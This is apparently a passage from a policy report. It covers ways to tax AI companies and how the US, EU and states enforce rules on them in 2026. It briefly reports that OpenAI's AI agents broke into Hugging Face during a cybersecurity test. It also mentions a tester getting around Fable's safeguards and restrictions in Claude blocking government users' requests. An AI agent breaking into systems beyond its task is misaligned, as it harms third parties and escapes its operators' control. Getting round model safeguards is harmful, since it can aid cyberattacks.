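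Rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion training a model. Nine fail, and the tenth brings in $12 billion. The winner seems to have earned an enormous rent, but the ten together earned only 20%. A tax that took half of the winner's $11 billion profit would leave investors with $6.5 billion of the $10 billion they put in, and they wouldn't have invested if they had expected that. The government can avoid the problem by sharing losses as well as profits, as Norway does with oil, but then it has to pay AI companies when they lose money.

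### Taxing systems that consume for themselves

In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use it for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then not reach most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now would leave less to tax later.

Suppose such systems have $100 trillion left after their own spending, and what remains after tax grows by 20% a year. A 4% tax gives people $4 trillion in the first year, while a 10% tax gives them $10 trillion. But the lower tax leaves more to grow, so after 15 years it brings in more each year than the higher one.

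In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, but this depends heavily on the assumptions. In the same economy, the best rate is about 11% if people are less willing to postpone consumption.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about taxing capital as long as people control the AI. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, and he thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. The model he discusses assumes that the government can still collect taxes if people lose control, but he asks why the AI systems would then let anyone tax them.

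### The main proposals

Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI. These are the ones that lawmakers and economists discuss most.

| Tax | Who pays | What officials measure | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI companies and probably their customers | Tokens or AI revenue | Change how they count tokens, or run models themselves |
| Levy in stock | Existing shareholders | Number of shares | Move abroad |
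| Data centre tax | Data centre operators | Electricity, receipts or equipment | Build elsewhere |
| Windfall tax | Companies with unusually high profits | Profit above a normal return | Report higher costs, or shift profits abroad |
| Digital services tax | Large online companies and often their customers | Revenue from local users | Earn money from services the law doesn't list |

A token tax may be easy to collect, because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. But a fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, and 100% when they cost $1. A modest tax can therefore end up doubling what customers pay without any new vote. It also raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage, which favours companies that sell expensive ones.

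A tax on revenue can raise money from an AI company that owes no income tax. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a bill that would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). If all of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had counted as AI revenue, the 3% rate would have raised $489 million from the company, which owed no income tax.

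Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that the tax has a double base because companies might otherwise escape it by changing the definition of a token, for example by making each one cover more text. A token base can also help when companies understate their revenue. Suppose a company charges an affiliate $2 billion for tokens that would sell for $4 billion to anyone else. If officials use the market value, the tax is $80 million instead of $60 million.

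Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. When there is none, Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax a company that uses the model to cut its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Officials would have to decide whether a company that stopped hiring after installing a model did so because of it. The tax would also rise with unemployment, so an ordinary recession would raise it even if AI had nothing to do with the job losses.

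Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax and tax people who buy AI services for their own use. If a bakery can plan its deliveries best with AI, a tax that drives it back to a worse method wastes fuel and time. But Casar wants to make it more expensive to replace workers, and exempting businesses would defeat much of that purpose. The exemption would also cover most of Anthropic's sales. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on labour-saving technology can be useful while redirecting research can still benefit workers, but not once AI has made most labour worth very little.

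### Half the companies' stock

A government can collect something valuable from a company that has no profit by taxing it in stock. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would do this to AI companies. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. It would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders' stake would be halved. Whenever it issued more shares later, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

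The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics, so it would reach chipmakers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business first. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms aren't profitable.

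The dividends Anthropic would have to pay could far exceed the cash it generates. Before its planned stock market listing, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, the public's half would be worth $750 billion, and people would be owed $37.5 billion a year. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, but its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in six months.

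Shareholders would surely sue, arguing that the government had taken their property without compensation. Investors might also fear a second levy, which is another case of the commitment problem. Korinek and Lockwood prefer that governments buy shares with tax revenue, which gives the public a stake without frightening investors but requires the government to raise the money first. Either way, the government would own part of an industry it also regulates, and a strict safety rule might reduce everyone's dividend.

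The government could instead tax the investors. A founder whose shares rise from almost nothing to $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until she sells. If she dies first, her heirs can sell at once and nobody pays income tax on that gain. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that ITEP would tax such gains as they arise or when they pass to heirs. Unlike a token tax, this would tax fortunes made from AI without making AI more expensive to use, though officials would have to value shares that nobody trades.

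### Data centres, windfalls and digital services

Governments can locate data centres more easily than profits. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, and estimated that it would raise $1.76 billion a year. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would pay about $88 million, a small sum compared with the roughly $41 billion it costs to build, so the tax alone would probably drive few such campuses away. But the tax would also apply to data centres used for other purposes, such as storing hospital records or streaming films.

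Senator Ron Wyden suggested taxing data centre operators' receipts and ending the immediate deduction for their equipment. Senator Mark Warner's bill would also end the deduction. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours lower taxes on investment, objected that companies might build data centres abroad. It prefers taxing the resulting profits, which works only if the profits stay in the country.

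A windfall tax applies to unusually high profits. If the government took half of any profit above a 10% return on capital, a company with $50 billion of capital and a $9 billion profit would pay half of $4 billion, or $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would currently pay nothing, while a chipmaker might pay a great deal. The American oil tax of 1980 was based on the price of a barrel instead of on profit, but AI has no standard product whose price could be used in the same way.

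Digital services taxes take a percentage of the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country. Because they don't depend on profit, they are hard to escape, but they fall more heavily on companies with low profit margins. A 3% tax takes 6% of the profit of a company with a 50% margin and 60% of the profit of a company with a 5% margin. Most of these taxes date from before ChatGPT and cover advertising, social media and online marketplaces, so they may not cover chatbot subscriptions.

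### Where companies report their profits

An AI company's most valuable asset is the right to use its models, which it can assign to a subsidiary almost anywhere. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of subscriptions in a country that taxes profits at 30%, and its local costs are $200 million. If a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax owns the rights to the model and charges the local subsidiary $750 million for them, only $50 million of profit is left to be taxed at 30%.

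| Arrangement | Tax where the customers are | Tax where the rights are | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local subsidiary owns the rights | $240 million | $0 | $240 million |
| Affiliate owns them and pays 5% | $15 million | $37.5 million | $52.5 million |
| Affiliate owns them and pays 15% | $15 million | $112.5 million | $127.5 million |

Tax officials can challenge the $750 million fee, but without a market price for such rights they have little to compare it with. A 3% digital services tax on the $1 billion of sales would raise $30 million regardless of the fee.

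Companies in less advanced industries already report large profits in countries where they do little work. ITEP found that H&R Block, an American tax preparation company, attributed a third of its global profits to Ireland, where it had 15 employees and offered no tax services.

### Competition between governments

Governments also give up revenue voluntarily to attract investment. Suppose two states want a data centre that would pay $100 million in tax, and each values the jobs and other benefits at $10 million. If both charge the full tax, each has an even chance of getting the project and gains $55 million on average. A state that offers a $10 million discount gets it for certain and gains $100 million in tax and benefits. The other state then has a reason to offer $20 million. They can keep raising their offers until no tax is left, although the company would have built in one of the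 two states anyway.

More than 30 US states exempt data centres from some sales taxes. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That may be a good reason for Virginia to keep the exemption, but the country gains nothing if the same data centre would otherwise have gone to Ohio. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute expects companies to build the data centres without all the subsidies, because people want the services.

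States can withdraw these benefits. In 2025 Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for the electricity that large data centres use, but the same law extended the exemption for their equipment, which is where most of the money goes.

Members of Congress worry about competition with other countries in the same way. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," said Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). This objection is stronger against a tax on American data centres than against a tax on sales to American customers, which a company would owe no matter where its computers were. Some in the industry accept the need for a tax. Amodei warned billionaires that if they don't support a good one, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

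### American pressure on other countries

Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in 2024. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. That August, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries that kept such taxes and to limit exports of American chips to them.

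Britain kept its 2% tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and collected about £800 million from it in the 2024–25 tax year. Canada had far more to lose because it sends most of its exports to the United States. Lindblom thought governments feared companies' investment decisions, but Canada dropped its tax because it feared the US government, which was defending the companies.

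American pressure also weakened the global minimum tax, a 2021 agreement that large multinationals should pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. If the affiliate in the earlier example pays 5%, the group owes another 10%, or $75 million. The low-tax country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

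In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have added taxes on investors from countries that treated American companies unfairly. The other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, then agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third of these steps, and Congress dropped the extra taxes. More than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

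American AI companies can still owe 15% in a country that collects its own top-up tax, as Ireland does. If a low-tax country doesn't collect one, they face only the American tax on foreign profits, with an effective minimum of 12.6% to 14%. The difference in rates is small. More importantly, other countries can no longer collect the missing tax themselves if Congress weakens the American one.

### What governments have enacted

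The United States has no federal tax specifically on AI companies. Casar's and Sanders's bills went to committee, and Wyden's proposal began as a discussion paper. Some broader taxes cover AI, such as the 3% sales tax Maryland has charged on data and information technology services since July 2025.

| Measure | Enactment | Durability | Enforcement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US corporate income tax | Passes | Weakened in 2025 by larger deductions | Collects little from AI so far | Bills to limit the deductions have not passed |
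| Casar's token tax | Not passed | Untested | Easy for sales, hard for open-weight models | Rate would adjust to unemployment |
| Sanders's stock levy | Not passed | Would face lawsuits | Easy to collect shares, hard to obtain dividends | Hard to reverse |
| Federal data centre taxes | Not passed | Untested | Easy to measure electricity | Easy to change the rate |
| Canada's digital services tax | Passed | Fails | Never collected on the due date | Not reached |
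| Britain's digital services tax | Passes | Passes so far | Passes | May need extending to chatbot subscriptions |
| Global minimum tax | Passed in many countries | Weakened by the American exemption | Depends on low-tax countries | Needs agreement among many governments |
| Minnesota's tax on data centre electricity | Passes | Too early to judge | Easy to measure | Corrected an earlier exemption |

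No measure in the table clearly passes all four tests. The British tax comes closest, and it avoids the problem of finding profits because it does not tax them. A percentage tax on AI sales could work in the same way, but the companies would probably pass some of it on to their customers, who might include the voters who wanted to tax the companies.

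## Whether governments enforce rules on AI companies

Tax officials can calculate a 3% tax on an AI company's sales from its accounts. Officials who enforce a safety rule have a harder job, because accounts don't show whether a model is dangerous. They need the legal power to act, information about what the company is doing, and the will to apply the rule equally, whether or not a company criticises the government. In 2026 the US government turned out to have much more power over AI companies than its lack of an AI statute suggested.

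### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department first used this power against Anthropic, over the company's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a risk to the military supply chain, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

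This chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August and mostly in Anthropic's favour. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. Its main argument was that Anthropic could access its models after the military installed them, but the government's lawyers had since backed away from that claim.

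The department had also acted under a second procurement law, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation, two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

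The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Both accept that the department can choose its own suppliers. The California court objected to the wider punishment, especially the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, while the Washington court considered whether the department could keep Claude out of its information systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree to do so.

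Anthropic had to wait six months for the August ruling. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court gave more weight to the military's choices during a war than to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given in rather than take that risk, even if it expected to win.

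### Export controls and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and expected the courts to block any attempt to do so.

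Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a statute that Congress had written for other purposes to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

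Rozenshtein, an American law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export controls. These cover information as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without inviting public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

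How well the law fits depends on what the department was controlling. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are technology in the ordinary sense, but people who use Claude over the internet never receive them. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled information if the model produced them. Using software on an American server has not traditionally counted as an export, though the House had passed a bill in January to change that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export law a strained fit and notes that Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have put model weights on the control list.

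The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Fable and Mythos became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

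On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request and without needing a letter, and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) agrees, calling the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". It considers this worse than formal licensing in one respect, because a company has no clear decision to dispute.

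The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, lists what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

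### Strength and arbitrariness

These episodes are strong evidence against the view that the US government is too dependent on AI companies to confront them. The government took two of the world's most advanced models off the market in one evening, during an investment boom that depends on such models. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a restriction that no published rule required.

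The export controls are also evidence that officials can use this power arbitrarily. If two models are equally good at breaking into computers and officials restrict only the one whose maker is suing the government, they may have found a real difference between the models' safeguards, or they may be punishing a critic. Outsiders can't tell which unless the officials publish the standard and each model's results. Hegseth gave people more reason to suspect punishment when he celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

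The restrictions on Fable and Mythos may still have been justified. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same, and it wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". So the critics object more to the lack of rules for using such a power than to the government having it.

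### What outsiders can learn about a model

To apply one standard to every AI company, a government would need to know a lot about each company's models. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the company may have used it internally for months. Only the company has records of how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which it stopped running, and what went wrong inside the company.

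METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn with the company's help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got extensive access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

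Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe most of what was missing in general terms. METR also used its access to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

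Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing evidence that would help rivals build powerful models sooner could make everyone less safe. But a public regulator could examine the evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do with loan records. METR could examine it only because Anthropic agreed, and a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to invite anyone. LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient. It wants mandatory incident reporting, with investigators who can follow up on serious incidents.

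### Who supplies evidence to rule-makers

Agencies also need evidence when they write rules, and a company could try to overwhelm them with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in responses to 40 requests for comment on AI policy from ten US federal agencies. The researchers filtered 13,698 comments to remove material such as short attachments and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

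For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Every kind of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organisations made over half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

Their method counts citations, though, so it misses a company's own test results, which may be its most valuable evidence but have no source to cite. It also can't detect what companies tell officials in private meetings, or whether a comment changed anything. Tran and colleagues discuss a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

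### Regulators' staff and budgets

Officials who receive good evidence still have to understand it. The three main government bodies that examine frontier models have very different resources and powers.

| Body | Resources | Powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Tests models by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Tests models by agreement |
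| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can impose fines |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $90 million a day, roughly the British institute's budget for a year. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because a regulator only has to test models, not train them. But it has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies, which can pay far more. The EU office's staff also have many duties besides supervision, including promoting AI in Europe.

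The British institute has the money but cannot compel companies to do anything. The US government had that power in June, but Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had hired none of the experts they needed and were deciding which models to approve through an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A government with few experts has to rely on one company's account of another's model. The trusted partner that reported the flaw in Fable was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells it computing power.

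### Enforcement in Europe

The EU has the broadest statutory powers over frontier companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

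A company that cares only about money will break a rule if what it saves, g, is more than the fine, F, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, p:

g > pF.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue could save $5 million by skipping a test. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which would deter it if it had more than a 1.7% chance of paying. But if regulators learn only what the company reports about itself, the chance may be lower than that, and a larger fine won't help much.

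The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them. It imposed its first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, 13 months after the platforms had to start complying in March 2024. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

European regulators can act faster under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published a list of changes the company had to make. OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data, and restored the service about four weeks after the order. The interruption lasted a little longer than the one for Fable and Mythos users, but anyone could read the reasons for it and judge whether OpenAI had met the conditions.

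### Enforcement by American states

California's frontier law took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can seek fines under it. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, so officials can learn about some dangers before a model goes on sale. The public will learn much less, because the office's annual reports, due from 2027, will describe safety incidents only in anonymised form.

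The law lets each developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it, which causes trouble when the framework's wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI answered that the framework didn't require them in that case. Such disputes give developers a reason to promise less, or to use vaguer wording, when they revise their frameworks.

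New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken it yet. Its maximum fines are less than the $5 million that the company in the example would save.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were working on a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

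The suit tests whether a state can hold a frontier company responsible for what its models do, and it may take years. Even if California loses, regulators could learn from the case, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. The tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s did much of their damage to the industry by exposing such documents. But a state can bring this kind of suit only after something has gone wrong, and a break-in at a software platform is a warning that does fairly little harm compared with what some people fear from AI.

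### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also ask a company to stop an activity without ordering it to. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption.

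On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. So even after the events of June, they did not publicly agree to everything the government reportedly wanted.

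The agency may well have been right to ask, since a flaw in widely used encryption could expose bank accounts and medical records before anyone could repair it. But its job is to break foreign codes as well as protect American ones, so it might want to keep secret some weaknesses that the public would be safer knowing about and fixing. Legislators and voters have little chance to weigh those aims against each other when the request is made in private.

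### Statute and discretion under the four tests

The American interventions of 2026 were partly democratic, since an elected president directed them. Polls suggest that most Americans wanted the government to do more about AI. But voting for a president is an even less precise way to choose an AI policy than voting for a legislator, and voters can't judge the framework because they aren't allowed to read it.

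| Test | Enforcement by statute | Enforcement by executive discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Legislators vote on the duties, often after weakening them | No vote on the particular restriction |
| Durability | Duties last until legislators change them or a court strikes them down | Officials can drop a restriction overnight, and the next president can abandon the policy |
| Enforcement | Usually slow, but the same duties bind every company covered | Can take hours, but officials choose the target |
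| Correction | Critics can read the rule and propose amendments | Critics may not know the rule, and courts can take months |

The difference in speed matters most if a model can do serious damage within days. A regulator that needs 13 months to impose a fine can't help then, but an official who can send a letter the same afternoon might. Discretion has few advantages for slower harms or for taxes. A company deciding whether to build a data centre or hire a safety team needs to know what the rules will be in three years, and it can't learn that from a threat that depends on one administration's preferences.

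Congress could write a statute that allows quick action but limits it. The Center for American Progress proposes that any order restricting a model require disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override it. If such orders also lapsed after 30 days unless a judge extended them, that limit would not have shortened the controls on Fable and Mythos, which lasted 19 days. But the disclosure requirement would have made the Commerce Department explain publicly what was wrong with Fable and why GPT-5.5 could stay on the market.
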